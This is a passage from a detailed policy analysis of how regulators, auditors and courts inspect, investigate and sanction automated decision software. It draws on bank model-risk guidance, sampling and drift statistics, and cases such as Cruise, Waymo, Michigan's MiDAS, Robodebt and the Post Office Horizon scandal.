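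A bank can have validators who don't effectively challenge its models, as JPMorgan Chase did in 2012. That January, its investment office adopted a new model that halved the estimate of how much the office might lose in a day. The bank's reviewers had approved the model even though it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The office went on to lose about $6 billion, and the bank's own investigation found signs that the reviewers had rushed under pressure. SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, was less than a year old when the bank adopted the model, and examiners did not stop it.

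### What the agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* also replaced a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guidance and the booklet on models in its examiners' handbook, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

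| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Inventory | Something banks should keep | A common industry practice |
| Validation | Generally by staff with no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation |
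| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank does not comply | Falls short of supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

Guidance is never law, but the Federal Reserve goes further in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* by promising not to criticise banks that ignore it. Examiners can still act if a bank breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it is unsafe. An examiner who finds that nobody validated a lending model therefore has to show that the bank is in danger or has broken a law, because the missing validation is no longer enough by itself.

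The case for the change is reasonable. A small bank gains little from an annual study of a model that barely affects its finances, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate models every year. However, the new text defines model risk as potential financial harm. The $30 billion threshold fits that definition but does less for applicants, who lose just as much when a small bank's model wrongly refuses them.

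SR 26-2 also excludes fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it would not have covered Colorado's benefits program, with its 900 incorrect rules. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves each bank to decide what controls such tools need. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest problems themselves.

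Examiners kept asking about AI in the meantime. In June, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the examinations, that banks had to map their use of AI in riskier areas such as lending and sanctions screening, say who could shut a system down, and explain how they would leave a supplier after a security breach (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Daily Record, 2026). In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The federal agencies had also promised in April to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, but apparently had not done so by early December.

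The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's official term for AI. The OCC (2026) assesses risk by the consequences of a mistake, how much authority the bank has given the software to act, and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test than SR 26-2's, which excludes rule-based software however much damage it can do.

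The OCC's framework has 16 components but no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them largely as things a bank "may" do, such as documenting what each system is for, what data it can reach and when a person must step in. Banks usually follow such documents closely anyway, as Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. But the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have not joined the framework.

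The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator has a point, because asking a bank better questions achieves little if it can safely ignore what the examiner thinks of its answers.

### Finding the software

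An inspector can start with an organisation's software inventory, but the most worrying program may be missing from it. Suppliers add AI features to products that customers already have, so a hospital can acquire a decision-making program through a routine update. The inspector can compare the inventory with payments to software suppliers, with network records that show data going to outside AI services, and with what front-line staff say they use.

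Governments have begun to publish inventories as public registers. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Some of the others may use no AI, but readers of the register cannot tell these from organisations that failed to report.

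The register's entries describe each system's purpose, users, capabilities, developer and intended results. About 24% do not specify what data the system uses. Few mention staff training, although some of the systems support medical and security decisions. Many mention no limitations. One describes software that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", without discussing poor images or forgeries. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools and leaves out the human judgment needed to run them.

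The researchers studied the register and did not inspect the systems, so a department may well have training records and error rates that it never published. But an outsider deciding what to inspect needs some of that information. A more useful register would add the software version in use, the date and result of its last test, who can overrule the software's decisions, and where an affected person can complain.

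Registers can also be badly incomplete. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, asked 70 organisations about their AI in 2024, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

### Getting records and access

A useful log records the inputs to each decision, the version of the software, the output, the time and anything a person did afterwards. An inspector needs the version to reproduce the decision and the record of what people did to tell whether a bad recommendation reached a patient.

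The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The companies that build these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Faults can stay hidden for longer than that. The coding error that sent false drug numbers to American veterans' hospitals went unnoticed for about 29 months, so an inspector with six months of logs would have missed most of the affected prescriptions.

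European market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, get access in stages. The developer must give them the documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test the system, through a remote connection if necessary. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check compliance and testing based on the data and documentation has proved insufficient. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also ask for documentation, and can request a technical test if the documentation is not enough.

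Examining source code only as a last resort protects trade secrets. Inspectors lose little by waiting when the software was trained on data, because they can learn almost nothing from the code about how it treats a particular patient. Inspectors usually learn more from a test environment, a separate copy of the software where they can enter invented cases without affecting anyone. The copy must run the same version and settings as the live service. The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most duties on high-risk systems, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027 or later.

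American health regulation has moved the other way. From January 2025, companies that sold certified electronic health records had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, its training data and how it was tested for accuracy and fairness. A federal rule of October 2026 ends these disclosure duties. When the health department proposed the change, it stressed the burden on developers.

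The disclosures were no substitute for an inspection, because developers wrote them. Hospitals can also check a tool against their own records. University of Michigan researchers did so in 2021 with a widely used program from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. But a small hospital has no research team to repeat that study and little bargaining power to demand the facts in a contract, so the rule removes its cheapest source of warning.

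Banks have long had the same difficulty with suppliers. The Federal Reserve accepts in SR 26-2 that a bank may never receive a supplier's code, data or methods, and recommends checking the model's outputs against actual results. The agencies are also revising their guidance on suppliers, and in November they extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

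### Re-running and sampling decisions

An inspector with logs and a test environment can re-run past decisions. Suppose the inspector enters 500 logged cases into the software version named in the log, and 30 of the answers differ from the logged ones. The log may omit an input, the organisation may have recorded the wrong version, or the software may give different answers to the same input, as language models often do. Running each of the 30 cases ten more times will show whether the answers vary. If they don't, the organisation has to explain what its log omitted or got wrong.

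Re-running the software on past cases shows that the records are accurate, but the software may repeat a bad decision. Someone qualified has to read the cases to find bad decisions, and nobody can read them all. In Utah's trials, doctors eventually check about a tenth of prescriptions or fewer.

If each decision has a 10% chance of review, each error has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. The chance that all *k* errors go unreviewed is 0.9ᵏ, so the chance of reviewing at least one is 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

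| Errors among the month's decisions | Chance that a 10% random sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

The first month's review will probably miss a fault that causes five errors a month. After six months, the chance that the reviewer has seen at least one of the errors rises to 96%, but by then the fault has caused 30. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample.

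Inspectors can improve their odds of finding errors by looking where errors are likely. Suppose software handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets five wrong, and the inspector has time to read 100. In 100 of the 1,000 renewals, the patient's last kidney test was more than a year old. The inspector could read 100 renewals at random, all 100 with old tests, or 80 with old tests and 20 of the rest.

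| Where the five errors are | 100 at random | All 100 old-test cases | 80 old-test cases and 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among old-test cases | 41% | 100% | Over 99% |
| One among old-test cases, four elsewhere | 41% | 100% | 82% |
| All elsewhere | 41% | 0% | 11% |

Targeting works very well if the inspector has guessed the danger correctly, and worse than chance if not. The mixed sample is usually the best choice, since the 20 other cases give some protection against a bad guess. Complaints, overrides, recent updates and unusual doses can suggest where to look. The inspector should not tell the operator the selection criteria in advance, or the operator may tidy up those files first.

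An inspector also needs to take care when reporting an error rate from a targeted sample, because the sample over-represents some cases. If the 80 old-test cases contain four errors and the 20 others contain none, the sample's error rate is 4%. But only 100 of the 1,000 renewals are old-test cases, so the 5% error rate among them implies about five errors, or 0.5% of all renewals. Any errors that the sample of 20 missed among the other 900 would add to that.

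One bad prescription renewal may result from an error that also affected others, so the inspector should work out which circumstances triggered it and search the whole log for them. Sampling therefore needs to find only one case of the error. If the program raised a dose because it ignored the date of a kidney test, a simple query can list every patient whose dose rose after an old test.

### Looking for drift

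Monitoring inputs gives the earliest warning of drift, because the operator knows who is applying long before it knows how their cases turn out. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the mix of applicants now with the mix when they built the model. For each group, they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and then add up the results:

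index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a lender's applicants were 50% salaried, 30% self-employed and 20% gig workers, and are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The salaried group adds 0.10 to the population stability index, the self-employed add nothing and the gig workers add 0.14, for a total of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a minor change and a value above 0.25 means the model should be reviewed. This lender should review its model even though 0.24 is just below that threshold, because its share of gig workers has doubled.

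The inspector also needs error counts, because a changed mix does not prove that decisions have got worse. Decisions can also get worse while the mix stays the same, for example when a new drug interacts with an old one and the same patients start to receive bad renewals. But error counts are unreliable in small samples. A clinic that reviews 100 renewals a month and has a true error rate of 2% will find four or more errors in about 14% of months by chance. If the rate doubles to 4%, it will find four or more in only 57% of months. An alarm set at four errors would therefore often go off when nothing had changed, and would often miss a doubling of the error rate. Pooling six months of reviews makes the doubling much clearer, with about 24 errors where the clinic would expect 12, but patients continue to receive bad renewals in the meantime.

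Averages can also hide rare disasters. Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describe it, monitoring may address both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. For prescriptions, an operator could count and investigate every case in which the software raised a dose despite a warning, without waiting for a trend.

The most reliable check compares decisions with later outcomes, such as unpaid loans or emergency admissions. It is slow, and some outcomes never become visible. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If a model starts refusing good borrowers, the bank's loan losses may even fall.

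### Looking for harm to particular groups

A sample of 100 decisions drawn from all applicants will include only about five people from a group that makes up 5% of them. Inspectors therefore need extra cases from smaller groups and must decide what a fair comparison would be.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The program predicted future medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. An inspector who checked only the cost predictions would have found them accurate. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

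An organisation may not hold the data needed to compare how its software treats different groups. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students to decide whom to check for fraud, using their type of education, their age and how close they lived to their parents. It did not record migration background. The foundation Algorithm Audit obtained totals by migration background from the national statistics office, which could link the records without revealing anyone's background to DUO. Students with a non-European migration background were clearly over-represented among those selected. The government apologised and agreed to compensate students.

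In July 2025 the OCC, an American bank regulator, told its examiners to stop checking for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Examiners still look for intentional discrimination, but neither the program Obermeyer studied nor DUO's score was designed to discriminate.

### Reporting the findings

Public auditors normally publish their findings, but American bank examiners' reports are confidential, partly because publishing an unfavorable one could cause a run on the bank. Outsiders therefore can't count how many faulty models examiners have caught since SR 11-7, which makes the long record of bank examination weaker evidence than its length suggests.

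In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*, one of the most detailed inspections of software in service. The Dutch had a strong reason to inspect government software because the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, a scandal over which the government resigned in 2021. The auditors' criteria covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and ordinary IT controls such as who could log in and change the program.

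Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in software that predicted where and when crime was likely. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what. The identity office could not verify for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, so it could not rule out worse results for some groups. Other failures left agencies open to data leaks and unauthorised access.

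The auditors selected the nine algorithms deliberately, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. Their criteria mostly test whether an agency controls its software, so an agency could meet them all and still apply a harsh or mistaken policy. But an agency that fails a criterion can see what to fix, which it rarely can from an overall accuracy figure. The Australian National Audit Office took a similar approach when it audited the tax office in 2025, and found the office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective.

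A report on a single program should state the version and period examined, how the inspector chose the cases, how many errors the inspector found and how many people those errors may have affected in total. It should also name who must correct each fault and by when. The Court of Audit can't order an agency to switch an algorithm off, but it reports to parliament, which can call the minister to explain why a fault remains.

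## Investigating failures and applying sanctions

Inspectors find some faults by sampling, but many come to light only when a patient is hurt, a car crashes or a claimant complains. An investigator then has to explain one bad decision. Because software can repeat the same error across many cases, the investigator usually finds other people who were affected, most of whom do not know that anything went wrong.

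### From one complaint to its cause

Suppose software renews a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, and two weeks later the patient is in hospital with internal bleeding. The patient had just started an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, so the software should have sent the renewal request to a doctor.

Investigators should first preserve the evidence, because the operator may update the program within hours. The operator should keep the exact version, its settings, the written instructions given to any language model, the logs and the input data, and should turn off automatic deletion. The Cicero Institute's model bill would make companies keep an unalterable snapshot of each version for two years so that the state could replay a decision. But the bill exempts components that the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which may have caused the mistake. Two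 years may also be too short, since Michigan was still reviewing its software's fraud findings almost four years after the software made the first one.

Next, the investigator enters the logged case into the preserved version of the program. If it approves the renewal again, the investigator can correct one thing at a time.

| What the investigator changes | Likely cause if the software now refers the patient to a doctor |
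|---|---|
| Adds the antibiotic, which was missing from the dispensing data | Bad data |
| Restores the developer's standard settings | Misuse, because the clinic had loosened the warning |
| Nothing works until engineers change the program itself | A software fault |

To determine whether supervision was poor, investigators must separately check whether a reviewer saw the request, for how long, and whether the antibiotic was on the screen. A failure can have several causes at once. If the antibiotic was missing because the chatbot never asked about new medicines, a fault in the software partly caused the bad data.

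Some failures have obscure causes. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, attributes the crash to a diagnostic function that wrongly flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code, and the federal regulator accepted the repair for all three affected vehicles.

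The investigator can search the log for the same circumstances to find everyone else affected. But if the antibiotic was missing from the operator's data, the log can't show who was taking it, so someone has to match the warfarin renewals against pharmacy or hospital records. Most of the patients found this way will be unharmed, but some will still be taking both drugs and will need a phone call well before anyone finishes the report.

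### Investigating to learn and investigating to blame

A regulator choosing a sanction needs to know who was at fault, but people who expect blame have good reason to say little. Aviation separates the investigation of causes from the assignment of blame. Under international rules, accident investigators aim only to prevent future accidents, and in the United States nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

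In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety assessment and supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's oversight of testing. Prosecutors concluded that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Engineers and regulators could learn far more from the board's inquiry than from the prosecution.

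The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors modelled on those in aviation. They will have powers to enter premises and collect evidence to identify and reduce the risks of self-driving vehicles, but their role does not include establishing blame. Police can still investigate crimes, and ministers will be able to fine the companies or order them to compensate people.

Separate inquiries cost more, and an injured person may reasonably resent an official report that blames nobody. A company could also try to withhold damaging evidence by claiming it is confidential. The best compromise is to let both inquiries use the logs and video while protecting what witnesses tell the safety investigators. England has a body that investigates health care in roughly this way, but welfare agencies generally have no equivalent.

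### Matching the sanction to the software

Most professional sanctions have a workable software counterpart, though each can fail in its own way.

| Sanction on a professional | Software counterpart | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A repair, then a re-test on the failed case and many similar ones | The repair works only for the reported case |
| Restricted practice | A narrower scope, or compulsory review of every output | Reviewers work too fast to catch anything |
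| Suspension | Withdrawal of the faulty version | The service stops, or the same fault returns in a renamed version |
| Fine | A fine on the operator | The operator treats it as a running cost |
| Loss of licence | An end to the operator's authorisation | Users lose their records as well as the service |

The Cicero Institute's bill would provide the full range of professional sanctions, from reprimand to revocation, and would let the state suspend a licence for drift. Utah's contracts have fewer levels of sanction, but the parties can amend them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy records that Doctronic's scope has narrowed, as its list of permitted drugs no longer includes butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, or flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

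### Cruise, Waymo and the case for smaller sanctions

Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could punish a driverless-car company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to stop the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

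On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the crash. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Even if the law firm's account is right, the DMV relied on the company for evidence and initially missed the most important fact, that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

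Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It halted its driverless service nationwide and never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Federal authorities imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over Cruise's crash reports.

Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, operating hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show it has corrected the problem.

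The DMV restricted Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, in November. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June, after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway construction zones. Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that the company paused freeway service and updated the software. All the recalled cars had the software fault, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

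The problem recurred in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November. Before the cars can return, Waymo must prove that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and it is keeping them off freeways because it has no lasting fix yet.

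The restriction was well aimed, because it removed the dangerous activity and left the city service running. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is roughly right, a full suspension could have put passengers at greater risk. But whoever let the cars back onto freeways after June had too little evidence that the repair worked. A better condition for their return would be a test on a series of closed lanes with a trained person on board. If the repaired version handled 300 in a row correctly, the regulator could be fairly confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of closed lanes.

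### Traffic notices without a driver

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so from 1 July 2026 California police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the car's remote operator about the notice, then leaves it with the registration papers in the car or hands it to a company representative. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as involving a danger to others. If the company doesn't, the DMV can restrict its permit or take it away.

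The notice carries no set penalty. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly found it unclear how they could check that a company had forwarded one. After the Cruise case, it is odd to rely on the accused company to forward the notice. The state could fix this cheaply by having officers send the DMV a copy.

Notices are more useful as data than as punishment. The California DMV listed them among the safety reports it proposed to collect, which would let it recognize when separate complaints from, say, ten officers describe the same fault. But Paoletto's account of the freeway ban doesn't mention notices. The DMV acted on the incidents themselves, one of which had spread widely on social media.

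Fines on the operator have a mixed record. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Its service grew quickly over the same period, so its cars may not be parking any worse. But the fines since January 2025 total nearly $1 million, or roughly $120 each, which a company that carries more than a million passengers a month in California can easily afford. A penalty tied to a specific harm may work better. Moon's *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (2026) describes a new rule that penalises companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

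### When withdrawal stops the service

If a medical board suspends one doctor, the practice's other doctors can see the patients, but a regulator that withdraws a software version may stop every copy at once. The effects can also cross state lines. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that, after California's order, Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

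San Francisco experienced the effects of a sudden stop during a power cut on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. California now requires an emergency line that staff answer within 30 seconds.

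A prescription service's failure would be less noticeable. Suppose the service renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, or about 400 each working day. At three minutes each, doctors would need 20 hours a day between them to do the same work. Somebody has to find those doctors before the service is withdrawn, because some patients will run out of tablets within days and a few drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly.

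The Cicero Institute's bill requires a company to have a continuity plan in case of insolvency, revocation or departure from the market. The company must name a successor to hold patients' data, transfer the data within 72 hours in a format that other systems can read, and set aside money for the transfer. Its insurance must continue for a year beyond the time limit for malpractice claims. If the company does nothing, the state can seize its bond and carry out the plan.

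These terms protect records and future lawsuits better than they protect tomorrow's patients. A continuity plan should also hold:

- an earlier version that the operator can safely restore, with its test results
- contracts with enough clinicians to handle urgent requests
- a daily list of patients whose medicine is about to run out, with the riskiest drugs first
- messages for patients and pharmacies, ready to send.

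The operator should rehearse the plan once a year by switching the software off for an afternoon. If the earlier version has the same fault, the clinicians are the only fallback.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan introduced software called MiDAS to detect unemployment-benefit fraud. It compared people's claims with their employers' wage records, and it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter even if they had worked for only part of it. Someone who lost a job in February could therefore appear to have hidden wages in March. The software sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software could find that they had committed fraud without any official reviewing the case. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages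 and tax refunds to collect the money.

The state's first review covered 22,427 fraud findings and rejected 93% of them. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had some part, making about 44,000 wrong accusations in total. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. It was still a poor safeguard, because 44% of the findings that involved a person were wrong.

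Legal-aid lawyers noticed the pattern first, because many of their clients told the same story. A union and several claimants sued in April 2015, and Michigan stopped making fully automated findings that August. It had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. A separate group of claimants spent seven years in court before the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million in damages.

### Australia's Robodebt

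Australia made a similar arithmetical mistake on a much larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, piloted in 2015 and expanded nationally in 2016, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, the government spread the annual figure evenly across every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's annual income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the student as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, although the student had earned nothing in those fortnights.

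According to the government's early figures, about 20% of people who received a first letter were found to owe nothing after they explained their income. The legal error affected more people, because a debt based only on averaging had no lawful basis even if the person owed something. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

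Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The government stopped relying on it only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case. It announced refunds in May 2020, and a settlement that year added A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

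### Why the appeals did not stop it

Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, identified the error in March 2017 when he ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no higher court could make a ruling that bound it, and it carried on with the other cases. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level. When people sued in the Federal Court, the government recalculated the first claimant's debt to zero, which removed the dispute. The next case survived partly because the claimant also wanted interest on a tax refund that the government had seized.

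The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also saw the pattern and reported on it in April 2017. The report recommended fairer letters and better help for recipients but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. Welfare groups, journalists and a volunteer website that collected people's stories had criticised the debts more strongly. In 2023, the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about their legal advice.

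A pattern of errors can go unnoticed in appeals even when everyone is honest. Suppose software wrongly accuses 34,000 people over two years and 3% of them appeal. If 40 hearing officers share those appeals, about 1,000 in all, each officer sees roughly one a month and corrects what looks like an isolated mistake. A clerk who counted all 1,000 by type of decision would notice that the agency was losing nearly every one.

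Splitting complaints between agencies causes the same problem. In Utah, general concerns about a trial go to the AI office, complaints about a practitioner go to the licensing division, and complaints about deception go to the consumer protection division. If each received two complaints about the same fault, none would know there were six in total. The AI office already receives monthly reports from the companies and must audit them, so it is the obvious place to combine the complaints by software version. It could then decide in advance what would trigger a pause. For example, if appeals or complaints about one kind of decision succeeded twice as often as usual, the operator would have to stop making that kind of decision until someone had checked a sample of the others already made.

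### One remedy for everyone affected

If such a trigger leads an agency to 40,000 automated fraud findings like Michigan's, the agency should stop collecting money that day. Pausing collection of a valid debt for a month costs little, but a tenant whose rent money is taken may lose their home.

The agency must then decide whether to review the cases one by one. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of one person's work. Instead, five reviewers can check a random sample of 400 in a week. If 340 of the sampled findings are wrong, the share of wrong findings across all the cases is very probably between 81% and 89%.

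With a rate that high, the agency should cancel all 40,000 findings and let officials reopen any case in which they have proper evidence. This would temporarily cancel about 6,000 correct findings, and some of those people would never repay what they owe. But keeping the findings in place would leave about 34,000 innocent people under accusation while they wait for a review. If the sample had found errors in only 2% of cases, cancelling everything would be hard to defend, and the agency should instead look for the circumstances that the wrong cases share.

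The agency knows whom it charged, so it should send refunds automatically, with interest. If it made people apply and only one in ten did, about 30,600 of the 34,000 would get nothing. The agency also has to withdraw referrals to prosecutors, correct its own records and tell any credit agency or employer that received the false finding. For losses that a refund doesn't cover, such as an eviction or a bankruptcy, people need a simple claims process. Its deadline should run from the day the agency tells them about the error, since many will not have known about it before then.

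An outside auditor should then draw a fresh sample from the original 40,000, including people who have moved or died, and check whether the money arrived.

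## Preparing courts to weigh software evidence and review automated decisions

An agency that admits its software was wrong can repay people without going to court, but if it insists that the software was right, a judge may have to settle the dispute. The court must then decide whether to believe evidence the software supplied, such as an account balance, or whether a decision the software made, such as refusing credit, was lawful.

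### How Horizon's figures became proof

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the Post Office's British branches. In 1999 the Post Office began giving them Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

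Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer-produced document once had to show that there was no reason to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were obvious or resulted from wrong data, and that prosecutors would find it harder to vouch for increasingly complex systems. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had also asked for the repeal, to make its prosecutions easier (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026)).

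The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecutor has to prove that the computer was working. But a defendant usually needs the computer owner's records to find a fault, and has trouble justifying a request for them without knowing what the fault is. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive", and points out that sub-postmasters were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants.

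Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey and stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that the Horizon accounting software might be wrong and repeatedly asked for more of its data than the Post Office provided. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that corrupted branch balances and noted in writing that it could affect court cases, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

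Juries may also have found it persuasive that Horizon worked for nearly everyone. Suppose 10,000 branches submit accounts each month. The software wrongly creates a large shortfall in 10 of them, and theft causes a real one in another 10. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but half of the 20 large shortfalls are false. A court needs to know how often such shortfalls are real, and it can't work that out from the software's overall accuracy alone.

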